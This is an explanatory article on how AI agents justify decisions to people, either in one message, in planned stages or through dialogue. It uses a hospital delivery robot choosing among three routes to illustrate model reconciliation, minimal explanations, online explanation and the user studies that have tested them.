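# Single-shot and multi-shot explanation by AI agents: when one explanation is enough and when an exchange is needed

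## What it means to explain a decision once, in stages or in dialogue

Single-shot and multi-shot explanation are two ways for an AI agent to tell a person why it made a decision. An AI agent is a program or robot that chooses its own actions to achieve a goal, such as delivering a parcel or booking a trip. In single-shot explanation, the agent gives its reasons in one message. In multi-shot explanation, it gives them over several messages, either in stages it has planned or in a conversation where the listener asks questions and objects. Both are studied in explainable AI, the field concerned with making AI systems' decisions understandable to people. Much of the field's evidence comes from classifiers, which sort cases (for example, loan applications into "approve" and "refuse") but take no actions of their own, so it matters which kind of system each study used.

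Researchers call the party that gives an explanation the explainer and the person who receives it the explainee, or listener. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) summarizes what philosophy and the social sciences have found about everyday explanation. People usually ask why something happened instead of something else they had expected, so a listener who asks about a decision was usually expecting a different one. People also want one or two relevant causes, chosen with their own beliefs in mind.

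### A robot, three routes and two listeners

Suppose a hospital robot has to bring a trolley of medicines to a ward a little after six in the evening. Route A takes 10 minutes, route B 14 and route C 18, and the robot chooses C.

The robot has two good reasons for its choice: the door on route A locks at six (fact 1), and the lift on route B cannot take the trolley (fact 2). It also knows that its battery has enough charge for any of the routes (fact 3), but this has no bearing on the choice. A nurse waiting for the medicines knows the three travel times but neither fact 1 nor fact 2, so she expects the robot to take route A. A porter doesn't know these two facts either, and wrongly believes that route C is closed.

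| | Route A (10 min) | Route B (14 min) | Route C (18 min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Door locked since six | Lift cannot take the trolley | Open |
| Nurse | Assumes it is usable | Assumes it is usable | Open |
| Porter | Assumes it is usable | Assumes it is usable | Believes it is closed |

The knowledge discrepancy is the difference between what the agent knows about the task and what the listener believes. The listener may be missing facts, hold false beliefs, or both, and the two problems need different repairs. Once the nurse hears facts 1 and 2, she can rule out routes A and B and see that C is the quickest that remains. The same two facts leave the porter with no usable route, because he wrongly believes that the corridor on route C is closed, and he may well conclude that the robot has made a mistake. He needs to give up that belief as well as learn the two facts. The robot also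 has less reason to mention the corridor. The door and the lift are its reasons for avoiding A and B, but an open corridor is so ordinary that nobody would think to mention it without knowing what the porter believes.

*Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) makes a related distinction in logic. Here φ is the decision, K_R is the explainer's knowledge, K_E is the explainee's picture of that knowledge, and ⊨ means "logically implies". The explainer's knowledge supports the decision (K_R ⊨ φ), but the explainee's initial picture either fails to imply it (K_E ⊭ φ) or implies the opposite (K_E ⊨ ¬φ). This distinction concerns the decision, while the one between missing facts and false beliefs concerns the facts behind it, and the two need not coincide. If the nurse has no view on whether the door is open, her knowledge leaves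 the choice of route unsettled. But if she assumes, as most people would, that a door is open until told otherwise, her knowledge implies that C is the wrong choice, even though she is only missing two facts.

### How much, over how many messages, and who steers

Explanations differ in how much they contain, how many messages they take and who decides what comes next. A designer can set each of these separately. The robot could put all its information about the three routes into one long message, or split two facts between two short messages. It could send the two short messages on its own schedule or wait for the nurse to ask.

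The literature often bundles these choices together. Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems*, describe most explainable AI as "one-shot, non-personalized, and one-way". "One-shot" concerns the number of messages, "one-way" concerns control, and "non-personalized" concerns the fit between the explanation and the listener. Personalization doesn't require several messages, since a robot that knows exactly what information the nurse lacks can fit a single message to her. Wijekoon, Corsar and Wiratunga (2022), in *Behaviour Trees for Creating Conversational Explanation Experiences*, contrast "one-shot" systems, which use one explanation algorithm for every user, with "interactive multi-shot" systems, which hold a conversation and draw on a collection of algorithms. If people did better with a multi-shot system, the cause could be the conversation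 or the extra algorithms.

In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, Sokol and Flach (2020) define interactive explanation more strictly than most. They count an explanation as interactive only if the user can change its content, for instance by asking what would have turned a refused loan into an approved one if income had to stay the same. Clicking through a set of charts about a classifier doesn't meet this standard, even though the system itself is interactive.

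A single-shot explanation comes in one message, and the listener has no chance to respond. It may be short or long, generic or fitted to one person. A multi-shot explanation takes more than one message. It is staged if the agent plans the parts and their timing without input from the listener. For example, the robot mentions the locked door as it sets off, and the lift as it passes the turning for route B. A multi-shot explanation is interactive if what the listener says or asks changes what comes next. For example, the nurse asks "why not A?", hears about the door, then asks "then why not B?" and hears about the lift. If the porter objects that C is closed, the robot can tell him that it is open.

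Some systems are hard to classify as staged or interactive. Mindlin and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Baniecki and colleagues in which specialists saw several explanations of a model's prediction one after another. The specialists understood the model's wrong predictions better than they did with a single explanation. The sequence resembled a conversation, but it was staged because the order was fixed. In the system that Mindlin and colleagues built, people click on questions from a prepared list and the answers appear in a chat window. This is interactive because each click determines the next answer, but the interaction is narrow because users can raise an objection only if the designers anticipated it.

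### Where the terms come from

Complaints about one-shot explanation began with expert systems, the programs of the 1970s and 1980s that applied hand-written rules to problems such as medical diagnosis. Mastaglio and Reeves (1990), in *Explanations in Cooperative Problem Solving Systems*, objected that designers of these systems too often treated explaining as "a one-shot affair". They had observed sales staff in a hardware store that stocked more than 350,000 different items. The staff kept their first explanation as short as they could, then followed up on whatever the customer had not understood. Mastaglio and Reeves wrote that computer manuals, by contrast, explained too much and therefore not enough. Their own program, which suggested improvements to code in the programming language Lisp, offered explanations in four layers, from the name of a rule to the full online documentation.

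In *Explainable Expert Systems*, the final report of a project sponsored by the US defence agency DARPA, Paris used the same phrase for a more specific fault. Conventional expert systems filled in text templates and had no representation of how they had put an explanation together. When a user didn't understand it, they could not offer another version or answer a question about it. *A Reactive Approach to Explanation*, from the same period, describes a system that records its goals and assumptions as it composes an answer and uses the user's feedback to guide the next one. *Generating Interactive Explanations* adds that some information is too complex to present in one chunk, so the explanation has to unfold over time and cope with interruptions.

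The same complaint came up again in machine learning. Its best-known explanation tools, LIME and SHAP, score how much each input contributed to a prediction, and the user typically gets one set of scores per prediction. Sokol and Flach called many of the leading methods "static, one-off systems". For *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022), Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues held half-hour interviews with 14 doctors and 12 policy researchers who used such tools at work. When asked what other features explanations should have, 24 of the 26 wanted some form of interactive dialogue. This is a strong preference among people who knew the limits of static explanations, but the interviews could not test whether dialogue would improve anyone's understanding of the model.

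In research on planning agents, which work out sequences of actions, the standard approach to explanation is model reconciliation, or changing the listener's model of the task until the agent's decision makes sense in it. Vasileiou and colleagues object that most versions assume the agent already knows what the listener believes, and that they rely on a single exchange. They grant that one exchange may be enough when the task is fairly simple or the listener needs to understand quickly. But they say it may fail when the decision is complex and calls for deeper understanding, especially if the listener's knowledge differs greatly from the agent's.

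This is a carefully hedged hypothesis, and it leaves open what makes a discrepancy "large". The porter differs from the nurse by one belief, yet the message that satisfies her leaves him worse off than before. A count of the items on which agent and listener differ would be almost the same in both cases. The robot's message fails with the porter because the robot did not know about the extra difference. If it had known, it could have addressed that difference in half a sentence.

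### How far dialogue has spread

*Beyond one-shot explanations* (Mindlin, Beer and colleagues, 2025) is a systematic review of systems that put these ideas into practice. In February 2023 the team searched three databases for work on conversational explanation of AI and found 1,339 records. After removing duplicates and screening titles, abstracts and full texts, they kept 15 studies. The search terms already included dialogue, and many of the records had nothing to do with explaining AI systems, so the ratio of 15 to 1,339 does not measure how rare dialogue is within explainable AI. Still, 15 is a small number of studies for an idea that was then more than thirty years old.

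Nearly every study had its own use case, from a treasure-hunt game with a robot to hotel recommendations, and most worked on toy problems. Twelve of the 15 focused on people who use a model's predictions, and three on people whom a decision affects, such as refused loan applicants. The systems mostly answered "why" questions, and only four answered "why not" questions, the kind the nurse would ask about route A. Most systems filled in text templates, much as the expert systems had done, and none composed its answers freely. None could recognise a false assumption in what the user said, so they would all have missed the mistake if the porter had asked why the robot was heading for a closed corridor.

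Language models have since removed some of these limits. XAgent, ECHO and LLMCheckup, all cited in *SimXAI* (2026), are conversational explanation systems that use such models. Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, observe that the AI systems people now use are conversational, so a user can ask why, interrupt for a clarification, or come back days later and expect the system to remember. But they argue that experimenters still mostly show people an explanation and measure the response, which misses follow-up questions and attempts to repair misunderstandings. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, surveyed 100 articles with user studies and noted that static explanations remain predominant. *On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI*, a review of 48 studies in which people tried interactive explanations, calls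 the evidence for their benefits unclear.

### What the studies measure

Part of that unclarity comes from the word "benefit", because researchers measure several outcomes that can move independently.

Objective understanding is what a listener can show on a test. A common test is the simulation task, in which people predict what the system will do in cases they have not seen explained. For the robot, the test could ask which route it would take with the trolley at five o'clock (A, since the door is still open) and which it would take after six without a trolley (B, since only the trolley rules out the lift). A nurse who had merely memorised "the robot takes C" would get both wrong. In their experiment with a classifier that predicts income, Mindlin and colleagues also tested people before any explanation, because people can make some correct predictions from common sense alone. They state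 that such tests measure functional understanding, the ability to anticipate what a system does, and are a poor measure of whether people know how it works inside.

Other tests directly measure how well people understand the system. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict bicycle rentals, deliberately using too little data so that it would make systematic errors, and gave it to 42 people. Participants answered multiple-choice questions, averaging about 48% on how the model behaves (guessing would yield 20%) and about 33% on where it goes wrong (guessing would yield 17%). Those with a chat assistant did no better than those with a fixed page of questions and answers, but the study is preliminary and too small to rule out a moderate difference.

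Such tests are fairly new in research on dialogue. Of the studies Mindlin and colleagues reviewed, only one, the treasure hunt, used an objective measure, and its explanations did not significantly improve performance. The others relied mainly on exploratory analysis and users' reports of their experience.

Felt understanding is how well listeners report that they understand, and it can differ from their test scores. In *JudgmentLens* (2026), a study of an AI tool for reading court judgments, participants who used the tool worked faster and reported a better understanding of the decision, but the researchers found no statistically reliable difference when they scored comprehension against a rubric. Psychologists call the underlying bias the illusion of explanatory depth. When people have an explanation to read, they overestimate how much of the workings they have grasped. Kruschel and colleagues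 warn that the fluent prose of language models could strengthen this bias.

Workload is the mental effort a task takes, and researchers usually ask people to rate it on a questionnaire such as NASA-TLX. It should be considered separately from understanding because a format can be easier to use without teaching people more. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compared a chat interface with a dashboard for decisions in industry and found that people reported less mental workload with the chat and that their decisions were, overall, no less accurate. A similar reduction in workload would help a nurse in the middle of a shift, even if she learned nothing more about the robot.

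Reliance is the extent to which people act on what the system recommends. More reliance is good only when the system is right, and following its advice when it is wrong is called over-reliance. Suppose a spill has blocked route C, but the robot's map does not show it. The robot truthfully explains about the door and the lift. The nurse now understands its choice completely, and she lets it set off with a medicine that a patient needs within half an hour. She could just as easily make the opposite error on an ordinary evening, by distrusting the detour and walking the trolley down route A herself to a locked door.

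## The case for one explanation fitted to the listener

Most complaints about one-shot explanation concern programs that send everyone the same message. They apply less to an agent that knows what its listener believes. People converse partly to find out what the other person is missing, and an agent that already knows this can go straight to the answer. The robot could work out which few facts would change the nurse's mind and tell her only those, so that she can get back to work.

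Research on planning agents has turned this idea into an algorithm. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) objected that earlier planners justified their plans only in terms of their own model of the task, which they called a "soliloquy". That may satisfy an engineer debugging the planner, but most other listeners have a different model, in which the plan may look like a mistake. The agent can't always solve this by choosing the plan the listener expects, since the hospital robot can't take route A through a locked door. Model reconciliation changes the listener's model instead of the plan.

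To do this, the agent must know the listener's model, and sometimes it plausibly does. *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2021) gives the example of a robot that searches a damaged building for a commander outside. Both started with the same blueprint. The robot has since found that rubble blocks some paths and that collapsed walls have opened others, and its best route uses a path that the commander's map shows as blocked. It tells the commander only that this path is now open. The two maps still differ elsewhere, but after this correction the robot's route is the best on both. The commander's false belief is like the porter's, and the robot can correct it in a sentence because it knows which map the commander has.

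### From two models to one message

The method needs an explicit model of the task that contains the starting conditions, the goal and the available actions, with each action's cost, effects and preconditions (what must be true before the agent can take it). M_R is the agent's model. M_H, the listener's model, is the agent's record of what it thinks the listener believes.

Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, which is infinite if the plan can't reach the goal there. Let C\*(M) be the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The agent has chosen a plan π\* that is best in its own model, M_R, so C(π\*, M_R) = C\*(M_R). It needs to explain that choice when the listener's model, M_H, has a cheaper plan, so that C(π\*, M_H) > C\*(M_H). For the nurse, route C takes 18 minutes and the best route seems to take 10.

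The agent first writes out its own model and the listener's as sets of statements, Γ(M_R) and Γ(M_H). The candidates for the explanation are the statements that appear in only one of the two sets, Γ(M_R) Δ Γ(M_H). The agent may edit the listener's model one statement at a time, either by adding a statement from its own model or by deleting one that its own model lacks, so every edit brings the listener's model closer to the agent's. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without this rule a planner could produce explanations that were false according to its own model.

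A set of edits E turns M_H into an intermediate model, M̂, and the agent checks whether its plan is the best one there. The explanation is complete if C(π\*, M̂) = C\*(M̂), meaning that the listener can no longer find a cheaper plan. A complete explanation in this sense may leave most of the differences between the two models untouched. A minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of edits that passes the test:

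E_MCE = the E with the fewest edits such that C(π\*, M̂) = C\*(M̂)

To find it, the agent uses A\*, a standard search algorithm. It starts from the listener's model, tries single edits before pairs and pairs before triples, and stops at the first model in which its plan is best. To save time, it prioritizes edits relevant to its own plan or to the plan the listener expects.

*On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh, 2021) restates the recipe in logic, which extends it beyond planning to other conclusions that an agent draws from its knowledge.

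### The search on the hospital robot

Suppose the nurse has never thought about the robot's battery, so her model lacks all three facts: the locked door (fact 1), the unsuitable lift (fact 2) and the sufficient charge (fact 3). Her model and the robot's then differ in three ways, which gives 2³ = 8 possible models, including those two.

| Facts added to the nurse's model | Best route in the resulting model | Minutes by which C seems worse |
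|---|---|---|
| None | A (10 min) | 8 |
| 1 | B (14 min) | 4 |
| 2 | A (10 min) | 8 |
| 3 | A (10 min) | 8 |
| 1 and 2 | C (18 min) | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | B (14 min) | 4 |
| 2 and 3 | A (10 min) | 8 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | C (18 min) | 0 |

The search stops at facts 1 and 2 because together they make C the best route, which no single fact does. The robot then says, "The door on route A is locked, and the lift on route B can't take the trolley." Fact 3 is true and new to the nurse, but the robot leaves it out because adding it never changes which route is best.

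Chakraborti and colleagues also give a looser definition, under which an explanation only has to narrow the gap between the agent's plan and the best plan in the listener's model. Fact 1 alone meets it, since it cuts the gap from eight minutes to four. Fact 2 alone doesn't, because a nurse who still expects the robot to take route A has no reason to care about the lift on route B.

Now take a nurse who walked past the locked door on her way in. She already knows fact 1, so her search starts from the second row of the table, where B looks best. The robot only needs to tell her fact 2, about the lift. Mentioning the door would repeat what she had just seen.

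The robot's two-fact message answers the question "why C rather than any other route?" If the nurse had asked only "why not A?", fact 1 would have been enough, because C is better than a route nobody can use. An agent that speaks once, without hearing the question, has to rule out every alternative the listener might have in mind. This takes one extra clause when there are three routes, but it could take much more in a task with hundreds of possible plans.

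### When the minimal message fails

After the message that satisfies the nurse, the porter still sees no usable route, because he wrongly believes that C is closed. If the robot doesn't know he believes this, it will run the same search as it did for the nurse and send him the same two facts, and its plan will still be impossible in his model.

The algorithm can handle false beliefs. If the robot had recorded the porter's belief, the set of differences would have included the correction "route C is open" (fact 4), and the search would have returned facts 1, 2 and 4, since no smaller set works for him. The mistake was in the listener model the robot fed into the search. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that an agent has no direct access to this model and must learn it, but they assume it is available so they can focus on generating explanations. Sreedharan and colleagues call the assumption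 "hard to achieve in practice" and offer methods for agents that are unsure which of several models the listener holds.

Trying to tell the porter everything would either leave the same gap or give him too much to sort through. The literature's "model patch explanation" lists every difference between the two models, but the robot has to compute those differences from its own record of the porter's beliefs. That explanation would cover the door, the lift and the battery, so it would again omit the corridor. To be sure of covering a belief it doesn't know about, the robot would have to recite its whole model. In a hospital with 300 doors, lifts and corridors, that means 300 statements, and the porter would have to pick out the three that matter to him, which would delay the medicines.

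A compromise is to assume that the listener knows nothing and state only what the plan relies on. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) describes using an empty listener model in this way to summarize a plan by the smallest set of causal links that justifies each action. The robot would then mention that route C is open, and the porter would be satisfied if it added facts 1 and 2. This works well for a plan that depends on one corridor, but for a plan with fifty actions, the list of facts that people normally leave unsaid becomes long again.

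Even when the agent knows the listener's model exactly, something the listener learns later can undo a minimal explanation. Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate this with Fetch, a warehouse robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. A user who knows none of this expects the robot to pick up a block, drive and put it down, and wonders why it tucks its arm before driving. The agent can answer by telling her that driving requires a tucked arm. But if she later learns that driving also requires a lowered torso, she will wrongly conclude that the robot skipped a step, because she doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso.

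The remedy is a "minimally monotonic explanation", the smallest one that stays valid whichever of the remaining differences the listener discovers. For Fetch, the explanation is that driving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it. An agent that expects to speak only once has a strong reason to prefer this kind of explanation, since it won't be able to correct itself later.

The basic method also assumes that the listener can plan as well as the agent. Anyone can compare three routes, but even with all the relevant facts about a long delivery schedule, a person may be unable to see that it is the best one.

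Another difficulty arises when the listener and the agent want different things. The nurse might know about the door and the lift and still object to route C because it takes a noisy trolley past sleeping patients. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) grants that preferences can count as part of the model, so that reconciliation still applies, but it instead uses the user's questions to add constraints to the planning problem. Reconciliation changes only the listener's model. The robot could tell the nurse that it minimizes minutes and ignores noise, which would explain the decision, but on a hospital ward the robot's priorities should probably change instead.

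### How short the messages are, and how long they take to find

Chakraborti and colleagues tested the algorithm on three standard planning problems. They made each simulated listener by deleting random preconditions and effects from the agent's model. In BlocksWorld, where the agent stacks blocks, the models differed on 10 points and the minimal explanations needed two or three of them. In Rover, the models also differed on 10 points and the explanations needed one or two. In Logistics, there were only five differences and the explanations needed four or five, so they were barely shorter than a list of every difference. Like the nurse, the simulated listeners only lacked information that the agent had, and none held an extra false belief as the porter did.

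The search can be slow. The four BlocksWorld problems took between 2 and 19 seconds with three differences, and between 48 seconds and nearly two hours with 10. Faster computers would shorten these times, but the number of candidate models doubles with every added difference, and each check requires solving a planning problem. The monotonic version usually took much longer than the minimal one. In Rover, it took 34 minutes or more, while the minimal version took less than two minutes.

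*On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations* gives a theoretical reason to expect this difficulty. It proves that finding minimal explanations, posed as a yes-or-no question, is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. This class contains questions of the form "is there some choice that works against every possible reply?", and computer scientists think its hardest problems are harder than NP-complete ones. Here the choice is a small set of edits, and the replies are the rival plans the listener might come up with.

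An agent can save time by replacing the full check with quicker tests, such as whether its plan works in the edited model and whether the listener's expected plan has failed. On two of the Logistics problems, this approach produced three-part explanations in 36 seconds, while the exact search produced five-part explanations in about 100 seconds. But if the smallest complete explanation has five parts, a three-part one must leave the listener able to find a better plan.

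### Tests with people

The main human evidence comes from two studies by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2019), reported in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation: An Empirical Study*. Both used maps of a simulated search-and-rescue site, with a robot inside and a human commander outside.

In the first study, students played the robot. They saw the true map, their own route and a teammate's outdated map, and marked changes on the outdated map to convince the teammate that the route was correct and the best available. Twelve students received only these instructions, while another 10 were also told to use as little information as they could. Each student explained 12 routes.

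The theory predicted that people would leave out irrelevant differences without prompting, but the first group usually marked every difference. Only the second group, which was told to be brief, mostly produced minimally complete explanations. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that the first group had little reason to be brief, since the maps differed on few points and there was no time limit. That is plausible, and it suggests that people produce minimal explanations when communicating takes effort. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) conclude from the study that people in many cases naturally work out explanations of these types. This is fair for the types as a group, but the minimal type became common only after the instruction to be brief.

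The form of the explanations also depended partly on the study's design, because the researchers had shown everyone how to annotate a map. Most students agreed that map changes were necessary to explain a route, but they were less confident that the changes were sufficient. Many added written remarks, some of which compared the route's cost with that of an alternative. Other students left out obstacles that the teammate would see the robot get past anyway. By that reasoning, the hospital robot need not tell the porter that route C is open if he is about to see the robot come out at the other end.

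In the second study, 27 people played the commander. They saw a map that might be out of date, asked the robot for a route and judged whether it was the best one or just workable. If unsure, they could ask for an explanation, which appeared as changes to their map. The computer chose at random among the minimal explanation, the full list of differences and a partial explanation that showed the route would work but didn't always show it was the best.

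Participants who asked for an explanation were "overwhelmingly able to identify the correct choice". Most participants found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. These results show that people can reach the right verdict from a short list of corrections, without being told every difference between the maps.

But the test was easy in that the right answer after a minimal or full explanation was always "the best route", so a player who simply trusted the robot would have scored as well as one who checked. Only the partial explanations could reveal the difference, and they failed to prove the route best on just four or five of the 12 maps (the paper gives both figures). Chakraborti and colleagues report that people judged these cases correctly too, which is better evidence of understanding. No group went without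 explanations, and none could ask follow-up questions. The experimenters also drew the commander's map themselves, so the robot always knew exactly what the listener had seen.

The analysis covered only people who asked for an explanation, and many didn't. When the robot's route was worse than the best route on the player's map, players skipped the explanation about 40% of the time. The scoring gave them little reason to skip it. A right answer earned 50 points, a wrong one lost 20, and asking for an explanation took away 5. A player who expected the explanation to settle the question could expect 45 points by asking, so guessing was the better choice only for someone at least 93% sure of the answer. Probably many players had not noticed that their map offered a better route, which fits the researchers' view that the main cause was people's limited ability to work out plans. People also asked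 about a third of the time when the route was already the best on their map and, according to the theory, needed no explanation.

The theory treats all edits alike, so two explanations with one edit each are equally good. In a smaller study, *Towards Understanding User Preferences for Explanation Types*, Zahedi, Olmo and colleagues (2019) found that people prefer the ones about the effects of actions. An agent could allow for this by penalizing other edits in its search.

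*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) says the evidence shows that model reconciliation is a natural and effective way to explain plans to people. It is effective for small maps and a known listener, but calling it natural overstates the first study's findings, since people rarely trimmed their explanations unless told to.

### Practical advantages

A single message reaches the nurse before the trolley leaves, and she doesn't have to be free to talk. A slow search takes up the robot's time rather than the nurse's, and the robot can often do it in advance. For example, it can start at half past five when the door is due to lock at six.

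The message also saves her from having to notice that something is odd, decide what to ask and put the question into words. That would have helped the players who failed to request an explanation they needed. When Sreedharan and colleagues compare explanation methods, they count both the questions the agent asks the listener and the facts it tells her as part of the burden. By that measure, an agent that asks three questions to avoid telling her two facts increases the burden.

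A fixed message leaves a record that other people can check. If the medicines arrive late, a supervisor can compare each statement with the door's log and the lift's specifications. She can also test the explanation as a whole by adding the stated facts to the robot's listener model and rerunning the planner to see whether C comes out best. A transcript of a conversation would allow the first check too, but its contents would depend on what the nurse thought to ask. Neither check would reveal that the robot was wrong about the listener. Someone would have to compare its listener model with what the porter really believed.

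Finally, one message can give everyone the same account. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that giving team members separate explanations may cause confusion and loss of trust when they rely on a shared picture of the situation. In their example, a commander has two false beliefs about which paths are clear, and a teammate inside the building has the same two and a third. A single message correcting all three is enough for both people.

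The hospital robot could do the same by telling both the nurse and the porter that the door on A is locked, the lift on B can't take the trolley and C is open. The nurse already knows that C is open, so the message is three or four words longer than she needs. On a ward with thirty staff, each with a different mistaken belief about the building, the shared message would need thirty corrections, most of them useless to any one reader.

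## The case for giving the explanation in stages

A single message can contain the right facts and still be hard to use. Suppose the hospital robot had to justify a whole evening's delivery round in one message, with a dozen facts about doors, lifts and pharmacy hours. The nurse would have to remember each fact until the robot reached the action it explains, probably while looking after a patient. On this view, a single message gives the listener too much information at once, and most of it too early. The agent can fix both problems without asking the listener anything, by splitting the explanation into parts and choosing when to deliver each one.

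Research on teaching gives some support for explaining in stages. *A meta-analysis of the segmenting effect* (Rey, Beege and colleagues, 2019) pooled 56 investigations of multimedia lessons. Learners who received a lesson in meaningful segments remembered more of it, applied it better to new problems and reported less mental load than those who received it without breaks. *Using commonly-available technologies to create online multimedia lessons*, which summarizes the same meta-analysis, puts the gain on new problems at 0.36 standard deviations and the reduction in load at 0.23, both fairly small. The benefits held even when the system set the pace, as it does in a staged explanation. But segmented lessons took longer, and learners who already knew the subject gained more in memory than beginners did, so splitting an explanation may help beginners least.

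### Telling each part just before it is needed

Unlike a teacher, who can pause while the learner thinks, a robot usually has to keep moving. Online explanation generation ties the parts of an explanation to the robot's actions. Zhang, in *EAGER Reconciling Model Discrepancies in Human Robot Teams*, lists it among the results of a project at Arizona State University and describes it as breaking an explanation into pieces and communicating them "online to reduce cognitive load". "Online" means while the agent carries out its plan. The method builds on model reconciliation, but the agent alternates between acting and changing the listener's model, each time changing it just enough for the next part of the plan to make sense.

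Suppose route A leaves the pharmacy by the east exit, while routes B and C share a corridor to the west for a few minutes before B turns off towards the lift. As the robot sets off, it tells the nurse that the door on route A is locked. She now expects it to take B, so she isn't surprised when it heads west. At the turning for B, it tells her that the lift can't take the trolley, so she understands why it continues along C. She has heard the same two facts as before, but each came just when the robot's next move would otherwise have puzzled her.

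The method has three variants, which differ in what has to match the listener's expectations:

- **The plan so far.** Everything the robot has done, together with its next action, must match the start of the plan that the listener would now make.
- **The next action.** Only the coming action must match, even if the listener now thinks an earlier one was wrong.
- **Any equally good plan.** The robot's actions must match the start of one of the listener's best plans. If the nurse knew of two 14-minute routes that began in different directions, the robot could start along either without explaining itself.

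A later part of the explanation can undermine an earlier one. Suppose there is also a 16-minute route D, which leaves by the east exit, and cleaners have closed it without the nurse knowing. When the robot sets off, telling her about the locked door is still enough, because she then expects it to take B. But when she hears about the lift, D becomes the best route she knows of, and because D starts in the opposite direction, the first few minutes of the robot's journey now look like a mistake.

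An agent can run into this problem if it works forwards, adding whichever fact repairs the next step. It can prevent this by searching backwards. It starts from its own model, where its plan is the best, and removes one fact at a time, checking after each removal that the best plan still begins the same way. Here it can't begin by removing D's closure, because the nurse would then prefer D. It can remove the fact about the lift, which makes B the best route, and then D's closure, which leaves B the best. It can't remove the fact about the door. Reversing these removals gives a safe order, in which the nurse hears about the door as the robot sets off, then D's closure, then the lift. The variant that matches only the next action wouldn't need this precaution, because once the robot is a few minutes down the west corridor, going back for D would take longer than carrying on.

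Waiting until the last moment also has a drawback. After the first message, the nurse expects the medicines in 14 minutes, and she learns that they will take 18 only from the second message, at the turning. If she has to decide at the start whether to fetch them herself, she needs both facts then.

An agent also has to judge which actions call for an explanation. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025), a study of a robot that helps with cleaning in a kitchen, reports that people wanted an explanation more when an action surprised them, and that they preferred a concise one that gave the robot's intention and the circumstances behind it. This fits the idea of speaking just before a surprising action, although the researchers left timing to future work.

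### The rover experiment

The Arizona State researchers tested online explanation by asking people to follow a simulated rover's plan and mark the actions that seemed questionable. Two of the 30 actions were errors the researchers had planted. Participants also solved puzzles, so their attention was divided, as a nurse's would be. The researchers recruited 150 people and analysed data from 94, in five groups. One group received the minimally complete explanation (the smallest set of corrections that makes the plan come out best) in a single message. Another received the same message split at random, and the other three each received one of the planned variants.

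Accuracy was 0.804 after the single message and between 0.852 and 0.872 with planned stages. People questioned 7.3 actions on average after the single message and about 5 with planned stages. Accuracy was lowest with the random split, at 0.746, so dividing a message does not help by itself. The theory would predict this. For example, if the hospital robot mentioned the lift as it set off and the door only at the turning for B, the nurse would spend the first few minutes wondering why it hadn't taken route A.

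The random split is the most useful part of the design because it delivered the same facts as the single message and changed only when they arrived. The advantage of planned stages is harder to interpret because the researchers excluded people who missed the two planted errors, and so selected participants partly on the outcome they were measuring. If everyone who remained had caught both errors, the groups differed only in false alarms, with about five after the single message and three with planned stages. Fewer false alarms is still a benefit, since they waste time and erode trust. But the experiment can't show whether planned stages made people more likely to let a real error through, which is a serious gap because the method is designed to make each coming action look natural.

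Messages that arrive during a task can also distract people. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, asked people to write about an emotional experience while a program rated how positive their text was. One version showed only the overall rating, and the other also coloured each word as they typed it to show its score. Before trying them, the 74 participants whose answers were analysed expected the word-by-word version to be more accurate. Afterwards they split 37 to 37 over which they would rather use again, and 13 people complained that the colouring was distracting. Yet a workload questionnaire found no difference between the versions. The study measured preferences rather than understanding, and the program coloured every word it scored, whether or not the score was puzzling, so a robot that speaks twice in 18 minutes should distract people much less.

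### Putting the facts in order

Even when an agent has to give the whole explanation before it acts, it gives the facts one after another, and some orders are easier to follow. *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming* (Zhang and Zakershahrak, 2019) illustrates this with two friends, Amy and Monica. Amy wants to go shopping at an outlet. Monica tells her that the car is ready, then that the rain will stop soon, and finally that the shops are closed for a holiday, so they should go to the park. If Monica had started with the holiday, Amy would have switched to the park at once, and the other two facts would have made that plan more attractive.

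Their method treats the listener as someone who replans after every fact, and it measures her effort by how much her plan changes each time. In one version, the effort of step i is the change in the cost of her best plan:

ρᵢ = |C\*(Mᵢ₋₁) − C\*(Mᵢ)|

Here Mᵢ is her model after the i-th fact, and the agent looks for the order with the smallest total. In the example, shopping costs Amy 5, or 1 with a car and dry weather, while the park costs 10, or 9 with both. In Monica's order, the cost of Amy's best plan falls from 5 to 1 and then rises to 9, a total change of 12. With the holiday first, it rises from 5 to 10 and then falls to 9, a total change of 6.

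Zhang and Zakershahrak also consider squaring each change, which penalizes big jumps, and counting the edits needed to turn one plan into the next. These measures can disagree. If the hospital robot tells the nurse about the door and then the lift before it leaves, her expected journey goes from 10 minutes to 14 to 18. If it mentions the lift first, her estimate stays at 10 and then jumps to 18. The total change is eight minutes either way. Squaring favours starting with the door (4² + 4² = 32, against 8² = 64). Counting changes of route favours starting with the lift, because the route she expects then changes once instead of twice. Starting with the lift seems wrong, since it doesn't matter to her until she has ruled out route A.

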